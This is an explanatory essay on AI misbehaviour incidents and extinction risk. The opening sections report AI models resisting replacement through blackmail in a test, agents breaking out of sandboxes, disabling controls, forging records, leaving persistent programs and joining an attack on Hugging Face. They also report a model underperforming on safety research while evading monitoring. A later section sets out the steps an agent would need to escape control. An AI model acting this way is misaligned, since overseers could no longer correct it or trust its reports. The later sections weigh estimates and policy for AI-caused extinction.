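Anthropic ran a more elaborate test in the same year, giving models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so this figure doesn't indicate how often a model would attempt blackmail in an ordinary office.

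In the 2026 incidents, AI agents resisted confinement more than shutdown. In the last phase of the Trajectory Labs tests, on machines with no internet connection, some agents tried to disable a fake control that appeared to be blocking their network access. In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. One concerns an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Removing a rule about obedience is a bad sign, but it is not the same as defeating a shutdown command.

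In the Hugging Face attack, ending one agent's run did not end the project it was working on. The agent's messages stayed on the board for others to use, and some agents set up programs that would send information back to the group after their own runs ended. The project could continue without any agent resisting shutdown.

### Careless testing or a predicted failure?

Many security specialists see these incidents as ordinary engineering failures. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told IT Brew that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy" with its tests. The agents had reduced safeguards, a route out of the sandbox and, in many cases, impossible tasks. Trajectory Labs also set an impossible task, and admits that it should have asked Epoch's permission. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* compares the breaches to familiar lapses, such as blocking one route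 with a firewall rule but overlooking a connection that leaves another open. California makes the same point as an accusation, calling the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

This explains how the agents got out much better than it explains what they did afterwards. A hole in a sandbox does not explain why hundreds of agents joined a break-in that they described as unethical in their own reasoning, or why some of them forged their records. Carelessness did not cause every hole, either. The agents left OpenAI's sandbox through a flaw in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. The October agents had a mathematics task and, according to Geekweek, the model's built-in safeguards were on.

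OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research than on matching tasks presented as work on AI capabilities. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. In a coding test described by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, it completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task had a safety label and about 16% when it did not. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag most of these sessions as misaligned. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, sees no evidence that Astra was pursuing a strategy. He thinks it may find such tasks suspicious but be reluctant to refuse them openly.

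Others see the attack as the start of what safety researchers have predicted for years. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that a machine pursuing any fixed objective will acquire whatever access helps and avoid interference. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack a "major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

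The prediction fits the agents' methods better than their aims. They broke into other systems and gathered resources, as Russell would expect, but they did so to pass an exam and showed little sign of seeking power that would last beyond it. The prediction also doesn't fit well with the caution of some agents, including one of Anthropic's models that backed off and another that tried to abort.

The evidence that misbehaviour grows with capability is also weak. If AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol similar numbers of runs, the split of 17 actions to two suggests that differences in training matter a great deal. An increase in incidents could also reflect growth in the number of agents. However, the same tendency to misbehave does more damage in a more capable model. A weaker model, for example, would have failed to get into Hugging Face.

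I think the engineering explanation is right about why these incidents reached outsiders, but more than the engineering needs fixing. We don't yet know whether the tendency itself is getting stronger. One way to find out would be to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether they had rewarded it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to do this. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover this question, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

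### The steps nobody has observed

To escape human control permanently, an agent would first need somewhere to run that its developer could not switch off. It could copy its weights to other machines, but no agent in the incidents above is known to have done so. It would then need computing power and money. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a hacked cloud account, and in late 2025 an Alibaba research agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. None of these agents is known to have secured a lasting supply of computing power or money.

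The agent would also have to stay hidden, or spread faster than people could remove it. OpenAI's agents communicated for roughly two months before the company understood the scale of the problem, but mostly because nobody was looking closely. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR found in a May 2026 report that agents could secretly start small rogue operations, but that these would not survive a thorough investigation. Denar reports that David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects models to get much better at concealment within six to twelve months.

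Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within the same period a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, and a botnet alone would not make the agents independent. Ordinary hijacked computers can't run a frontier model, so the agents would still depend on large data centres, where the developer could cut them off once it knew what was happening. If an equally capable model were open-weight, no single company could switch off every copy.

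## How AI could cause human extinction, and how likely that is

An AI agent that permanently escaped its developer's control would still be far from able to kill everyone. Arguments that AI could cause human extinction mostly concern large numbers of much more capable systems pursuing goals that nobody meant to give them. People could also use AI to kill deliberately, or a society could hand over so much of its work and decision-making to AI that it no longer needed humans.

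Many of the best-known estimates combine extinction with outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Both are existential catastrophes, but someone who expects humans to lose control may still doubt that they will all die.

### The argument in six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), starts from much the same idea as Stuart Russell: almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and less interference. A system whose goal differs from what people want therefore has a reason to take computers and money from them. Such a system would also resist people's efforts to contain the damage, which a melted-down nuclear reactor, however destructive, doesn't do.

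Carlsmith turned this idea into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
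| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

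Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 reflects his uncertainty about how hard the technical problem is. Developers might remove most power-seeking by training against it whenever they see it, but a system might behave well only until its release.

He expects smaller failures to come first and give people time to react, which is one reason he doesn't give premise 4 a higher probability. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could count as an early warning of this kind, though it did far less damage. Even a disaster that did a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of defeating humanity. Governments might respond to it with bans or treaties, so he puts the chance of further escalation at only 40%.

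In premise 6, Carlsmith says he thinks that losing power permanently and unintentionally would very probably ruin humanity's long-term prospects, whether or not people survived. His 5% therefore includes outcomes in which people survive, and is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

### How much the result depends on the inputs

Halving all six probabilities lowers the result from about 5% to 0.08%. Doubling only the two 40% figures raises it to about 21%. A reader who now considers premise 1 certain but changes nothing else gets 8%. Carlsmith tried low and high inputs and got results from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

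Chains like this can also mislead because their premises depend on one another. Suppose three things must all go wrong, and each has a 50% chance. The chance of all three is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if a single unknown fact determines all three, such as whether anyone can reliably control an AI system's goals.

Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer if each one takes full account of the earlier premises, as Carlsmith intends, but that is hard to do. A world in which power-seeking AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage is probably one where the technical problem is difficult and governments have reacted slowly. Someone who judges the next step by today's conditions will underestimate its probability.

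Splitting an event into more stages also tends to lower the estimated probability, because people are reluctant to give any stage 99%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith checked for it by cutting his argument to three premises and again got about 5%, but he already knew his first estimate. He adds a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his chain of premises. He also admits that most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, which may have influenced his numbers.

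### Could anything kill every human?

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a method of killing. Researchers at RAND looked for one in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their starting hypothesis was that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out. They didn't ask whether an AI would try, only whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

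Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI set off all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team found it harder to dismiss extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The attacker would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off once the pandemic began.

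The team also couldn't rule out extinction through deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange this production without international monitors stopping it.

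The team thinks neither disaster could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, and persuade people to help while hiding its purpose. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed to find the survivors, so it could not rely on people to run its power stations.

A person who used AI to try to kill everyone would face the same physical obstacles as an AI pursuing that goal on its own. The AI would not need to form the goal itself, but very few people want the whole species dead, and a human attacker would have to stay alive long enough to kill everyone else. Extinction through deliberate misuse therefore seems much less likely than an attack that kills millions.

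The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. An AI that took control by a similar show of force could then take as long as it needed to kill everyone else. The group adds that a system much smarter than RAND's researchers might use methods other than the three they thought of.

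The Dutch example is weaker than it looks, because most people could expect to survive the occupation. People who expected to die if they surrendered would have more reason to keep fighting, unless the AI deceived them into thinking they would survive. Still, the objection shows that RAND's study addressed a narrower question than whether AI could lead to extinction. RAND tested whether an AI could kill everyone with a particular weapon, not whether people might first lose the ability to resist.

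### Losing power without a rebellion

People could also lose that ability without any AI system disobeying an instruction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work.

About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas help supply a customer's coffee because the customer can pay for it, and most customers earn their money by working. If AI did nearly all work more cheaply, wages would fall and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions might lose business to a faster rival that did not.

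People could lose political power in the same way. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would need its citizens' labour less, and so have less reason to represent them. Those companies could spend some of their profits persuading voters and officials to let them replace more workers. The usual remedies for losing income or political power might fail together, because people would need each to protect the other.

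In the milder version, people live comfortably on dividends or a state income but have less and less say in an economy that mostly serves AI operations. In the harsher one, humans go extinct because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford the basics, or because those businesses neglect the supply chains that keep humans alive until they fail.

Oil states offer mixed evidence about how governments behave when they don't depend on taxing workers. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits but little political power. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, perhaps because it was one before it found oil. Strong institutions may therefore survive the change if they are in place beforehand, though even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries.

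*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions gradual scenarios of this kind, which assume that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might instead cause unrest or destroy demand for what AI companies sell. The early stages are easy to believe, but extinction also requires people everywhere to lose the power to reverse the process while they could see their position getting worse.

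### AI that builds better AI

People would have much less time to notice and respond if AI began to improve itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility, called recursive self-improvement, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

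The paper focuses on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while new chips need factories that take years to build. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026. If AI reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million of them, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies currently employ.

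More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues model the growth of software quality, A, as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to quality, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

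Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes about two weeks, and all nine take about 17 months. Progress would then be at least ten times as fast as today.

This calculation assumes that AI has already taken over all the research and that computing power and data never run short. The estimates of r are also very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew quickly over the same period and could explain some of the progress attributed to research.

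Whether a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible also depends on how large experiments need to be. A fixed supply of chips would prevent one if researchers had to test ideas at a scale that grows with the biggest models, but it might not if small experiments predict large results well. Training runs can also take three months or more, and Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers how such delays between rounds of research would affect an explosion.

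Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and might come soon. They think productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one, but are probably getting close. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. In the title of its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the group says the explosion will probably happen in 2027.

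Faster progress would weaken the main protection in Carlsmith's argument, which is that people see smaller failures and correct them. It might also help threats more than defences. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but vaccines have to reach each patient, while viruses spread by themselves. As AI took over the research, fewer people would understand it well enough to spot a problem, and a misaligned system could build its own flaws into its successors. A government that feared a rival's sudden lead might attack first. Chan and colleagues describe extinction as the most extreme possible result of losing control of AI, but don't estimate its probability.

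### Certain death or a normal technology

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system performs well, but don't design its goals, and that nobody can interpret the resulting numbers. Training for one goal may then produce a system that pursues a different one, they argue, much as evolution selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception.

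Almost any such goal would be easier to achieve with the resources that humans live on. A superintelligence would also win a conflict with humans over those resources, even if we can't predict how, just as a chess player can be sure of losing to a top chess program without being able to predict its moves.

They are so confident largely because they expect no second chance. Engineers usually learn from failures, but AI developers can practise controlling only systems too weak to overpower them. The first real test of their control methods would be the first system strong enough to kill everyone, and if those methods failed, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

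The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because it takes time to invent methods, turn them into useful products and get organisations to adopt those products. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that the danger comes from power, not from intelligence alone, and that people decide how much power to give a machine. In their view, no sensible company would put an AI in charge of something important before it had proved reliable in less important work, and operators can monitor it and limit its access as they do with other hazardous equipment.

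Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system that understood its situation would behave well in minor work until it no longer had to, so a good record would prove little. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this requires a deception that no test, monitor or rival AI detects. The argument also makes the theory very hard to refute, since good behaviour no longer counts against it.

The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against the normal-technology view, because it happened during a test, so careful deployment would not have prevented it. But the damage was limited, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

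Their point about slow adoption applies better to hospitals than to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both slow adoption and strict speed limits on progress. Chan and colleagues concede more, accepting that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much where progress depends on physical experiments, supply chains and permits, and that AI could excel at mathematics or hacking long before it excelled at everything. This would give society extra time, which Yudkowsky and Soares think it won't have.

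Some of the disagreement is testable. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, says both predictions are already wrong or soon will be. This seems premature for persuasion, because the small charity donations that AI persuaded people to make in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues were hardly against the donors' interests.

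The case for near-certain extinction requires both that people fail to control an AI's goals and that the AI gains overwhelming power before anyone can correct it. RAND's four requirements suggest how much the second step would take. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, but that is more a reason for uncertainty than for confidence that everyone would die.

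### What the probability estimates measure

People often call their personal estimate of the chance of an AI disaster "p(doom)", but they don't always mean the same disaster. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Three of the four questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes had a median answer of 5%, and the other had 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Headlines reported this as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but the questions also covered permanent disempowerment.

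The question with the 10% median asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI. A broader question, about disasters from any kind of AI advance, had a median of 5%, even though the broader outcome includes the narrower one and so must be at least as probable. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap still suggests that a small change in wording can double people's estimates. The survey also predates the autonomous agents of 2026.

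In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to directly cause a disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their median estimates. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the estimate is 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, it is 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. A disaster that killed about 800 million people would count, so the chance of extinction must be lower than these figures.

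An earlier tournament by the same institute, in 2022, did ask about extinction. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

Individual estimates tend to be higher and vaguer. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. In September 2025, Dario Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which doesn't necessarily mean extinction. A person quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) dismisses such numbers as "gut feeling".

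| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Mostly no date | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
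| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction | Within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

Estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and dates and rest on different assumptions, but the superforecasters and AI experts of 2022 answered the same question and their estimates still differed eightfold. They may have approached the question differently. A forecaster who starts from similar cases sees that no technology has ever wiped out humanity and that predictions of the end of the world have a poor record. Someone who starts from how AI could cause extinction, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, asks what would stop it and finds little. Both can know the same facts and give estimates that differ by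 a factor of 100, because it isn't clear which past events resemble the arrival of machines more capable than people.

Very small probabilities are also hard to judge. Few people have a feel for the difference between 0.1% and 1%, and a respondent who wants to express a slight but real worry may write 5%.

### Why nobody can score the forecasts

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against a track record, because extinction can happen only once and would leave no one alive to check. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 days can count how many of those days it rained.

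Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which extinction forecasts were better. A forecaster who gave extinction by then a 10% chance gave survival 90%, and one who gave extinction 0.1% gave survival 99.9%. The second survival figure is only 1.11 times the first, so survival would barely favour the sceptic. A good record on elections and wars is some reason to trust a forecaster, but those events, unlike human extinction, have many precedents.

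People can check predictions about the steps that would come before extinction. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Researchers can also measure whether automation is speeding up AI progress, and whether small experiments predict the behaviour of large models, but only the companies developing AI have much of the data this would require.

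## Weighing an uncertain chance of extinction in law

Regulators can't check estimates of the probability of human extinction against past cases, but they may still have to decide whether to impose costly rules to reduce it. A legislature can decide without putting a value on the reduction, but American federal agencies usually have to estimate whether a major rule's benefits justify its costs. These agencies have a standard way of valuing small changes in the risk of death.

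### The value of a small change in risk

Agencies use a figure called the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $13.7 million. The figure measures what people would pay for slightly more safety, not what anyone would accept in return for certain death. American agencies infer it mainly from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs.

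The current table in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists the value of a statistical life as $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025. If a rule cut the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, it would prevent 34,000 deaths on average among 340 million Americans. The rule would be worth about $466 billion at the 2024 value, or $483 billion at the 2025 value.

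| Cut in the chance of everyone's death | American deaths avoided on average | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 3.4 million | $46.6 trillion |
| 0.1 points | 340,000 | $4.66 trillion |
| 0.01 points | 34,000 | $466 billion |
| 0.001 points | 3,400 | $46.6 billion |
| 0.0001 points (one in a million) | 340 | $4.66 billion |

The population is known almost exactly, and economists' estimates of the value of a life might differ by a factor of two or so. Estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of 100 or more, so most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the probability. A regulator also needs to know how much of the risk the rule would remove, because a rule that doesn't reduce the risk is worth nothing, even if the risk is 10%. Removing a tenth of a 0.1% risk is worth $466 billion.

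Agencies also give future benefits less weight. If the rule prevented a disaster ten years from now, the $466 billion would be worth about $347 billion at a discount rate of 3% a year and $237 billion at 7%.

The method becomes less reliable for large risks because people can't pay the implied amount at once, however much they value their lives. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $137,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

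The economist Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, also questions whether the loss of humanity equals the sum of individual deaths. She looked at US spending on deflecting asteroids, which could also kill everyone. About $3 billion may have cut the risk to Americans over ten years by 12 in a million, which implies a value of only about $0.75 million per life. At that value, the 0.01-point cut would be worth about $26 billion.

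Perhaps people mind extinction less than the standard method assumes, or find such small probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier adds that a country can't keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself, so each government has a reason to let others pay. The asteroid figure shows what governments have been willing to spend, which may be too little.

### How much would be worth spending?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They put its cost at less than $400 billion and assume that it reduces the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Even with a low value of $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, they estimate the benefit to Americans at $646 billion.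 However, the 0.1-point reduction is their own judgement, and only part of the programme concerns AI.

Jones (2025) considers the risk from AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the next ten years. He also assumes that at most half of this risk can be removed, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That is roughly five times the share of GDP that the United States spends on its military.

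If the initial risk is 0.1%, the best amount to spend is zero, because the first dollar brings only about 30 cents of benefit, compared with roughly $3 at a 1% risk. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

These results come from a calculation that ignores future generations. Their weakest input is how much spending reduces the risk, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research or regulation lowers the chance of extinction. Jones also assumes that AI will be developed, so his model is of little use for judging rules that would delay it.

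### The dismal theorem

The expected loss, an average weighted by probability, can be infinite when the worst cases are bad enough. Suppose a technology has a one-in-100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, a one-in-500 chance of causing $10 trillion and a one-in-2,500 chance of causing $100 trillion. These outcomes add $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion to the expected loss. If the pattern continues, each worse outcome adds more than the last and the total has no limit.

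In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the "dismal theorem" about climate change. Uncertainty about how far the planet will warm gives the probabilities a "fat tail", meaning that they fall slowly as outcomes get worse. In his model, the harm from losing income also grows without limit as income approaches zero. The expected benefit of preventing disaster is then infinite, so cost-benefit analysis can't rank one precaution above another.

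William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this happens only if the tail is fat enough and people are sufficiently averse to risk. A simple fix is to cap the loss. If each death is valued at $13.7 million, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would cost about $4,700 trillion, which is enormous but finite. As Weitzman recognised, the answer then depends heavily on the cap and on the probability of the worst outcomes. For AI, there is less evidence about the probability of these outcomes than of any others.

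### Precaution and keeping options open

European environmental law starts instead from the precautionary principle. In the widely used version from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, attacked stronger versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that if regulators must block anything that might be dangerous, they must also block many of their own rules, since banning a medicine or a power source can kill people too. He defended a narrower principle for catastrophic harm, under which regulators should take even an unlikely catastrophe seriously and pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. They should still prefer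 the cheapest effective measures and consider the new risks those measures create.

When nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein thinks it may sometimes make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case. This works well if a $50 billion rule would definitely prevent extinction, because the worst case with the rule is losing $50 billion. It doesn't help if the rule might fail, because extinction is then the worst case with or without the rule.

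Another argument for caution is that a government can allow a technology later but can't undo a catastrophe. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Suppose a new AI system would bring $100 billion in benefits but has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Releasing it now is worth $50 billion on average. Waiting a year costs $10 billion, but if research during that year would show for certain whether the system is dangerous, waiting is worth $85 billion on average, because the company would release the system only if it was safe.

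With these numbers, waiting is better whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1.1%, provided we would learn something from the research. If we wouldn't, the delay just costs $10 billion. Delay can also close off options, for instance if a less careful competitor releases a similar system first.

### What delay costs

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% annual chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they value another year of life more relative to further consumption. Eventually it reaches 10, and society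 should stop using AI.

How soon it should stop depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth.

| Value of extra wealth | Annual extinction risk | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Falls quickly | 1% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Either | 2% | 0 | None | None |

The "slow" row uses the standard assumption that each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing. This leads to a one-in-three chance of extinction, which few voters would accept. Yet if the annual risk is 2%, society should stop at once, because 10 divided by 2 is 5, which is already below 6. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. An online extension for non-economists, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, adds economic growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for accepting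 a high risk.

The argument against delay is stronger if AI saves lives as well as making people richer. Jones finds that large extinction risks can be worth taking if AI greatly reduces deaths from other causes, because the benefit and the risk are then both measured in lives.

About three million Americans die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, postponing it by a year would lead to about 300,000 more deaths. A 0.09% chance of extinction would kill as many Americans on average. To save lives overall, a one-year delay would therefore have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points, about a quarter of the total risk that superforecasters estimated in 2022.

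This comparison leaves out future generations and the fact that most people who die in an ordinary year are old. Both omissions make delay look worse than it is. The one-tenth figure is also a guess, but someone who accepts speculative estimates of the danger has little reason to reject estimates of the cures for being speculative.

### Can a made-up probability justify a real rule?

If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any rule. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that you can't rule out. In the same way, an advocate could demand nearly anything by inventing a one-in-a-billion risk to a future population of trillions of trillions.

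Counting only people alive today limits this problem. A one-in-a-trillion cut in the chance of every American's death is worth about $4,700, less than a hearing would cost. Shulman and Thornley argue that if governments treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly important, they would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people now for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety.

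Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, have a more basic objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of estimating a probability. Insurers count similar past events, but nothing similar enough to AI-caused extinction has happened. Physicists can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which yields guesses that are not evidence even when expressed as percentages.

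*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) likewise describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety decisions with very high uncertainty. It also works poorly for harms that are hard to measure in dollars.

When the probability of extinction is very small, a regulator may not know whether a rule raises or lowers it. A strict rule could prevent a disaster by slowing down a careless company, or cause one by helping a more careless company abroad. If the two effects were equally likely and equally large, the rule would have no expected benefit, however terrible extinction would be.

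One reply is that a regulator can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. If a rule costs $10 billion, its benefits match its cost if it lowers the chance that every American dies by about one in 466,000. Anyone who rejects the rule because of its cost is implicitly assuming that it would lower the chance by less than that. Agencies often calculate a break-even point of this kind when they can't estimate a benefit directly, as American officials have done for counter-terrorism rules.

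The break-even point makes it easier to see what people disagree about. To break even, a $1 trillion restriction would have to cut the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, 100 times as much as the $10 billion rule. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.01% can support the cheaper rule but not the restriction. The calculation assumes that the rule reduces the risk, so it doesn't address the worry that a rule might backfire.

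Some measures are worth taking even if the chance of extinction is negligible. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, cutting its annual probability from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. They expect their proposed vaccine, detection and laboratory-safety measures to cost less than that and reduce the risk by more. Faster security patches and DNA screening would also protect people from human criminals as well as from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates.

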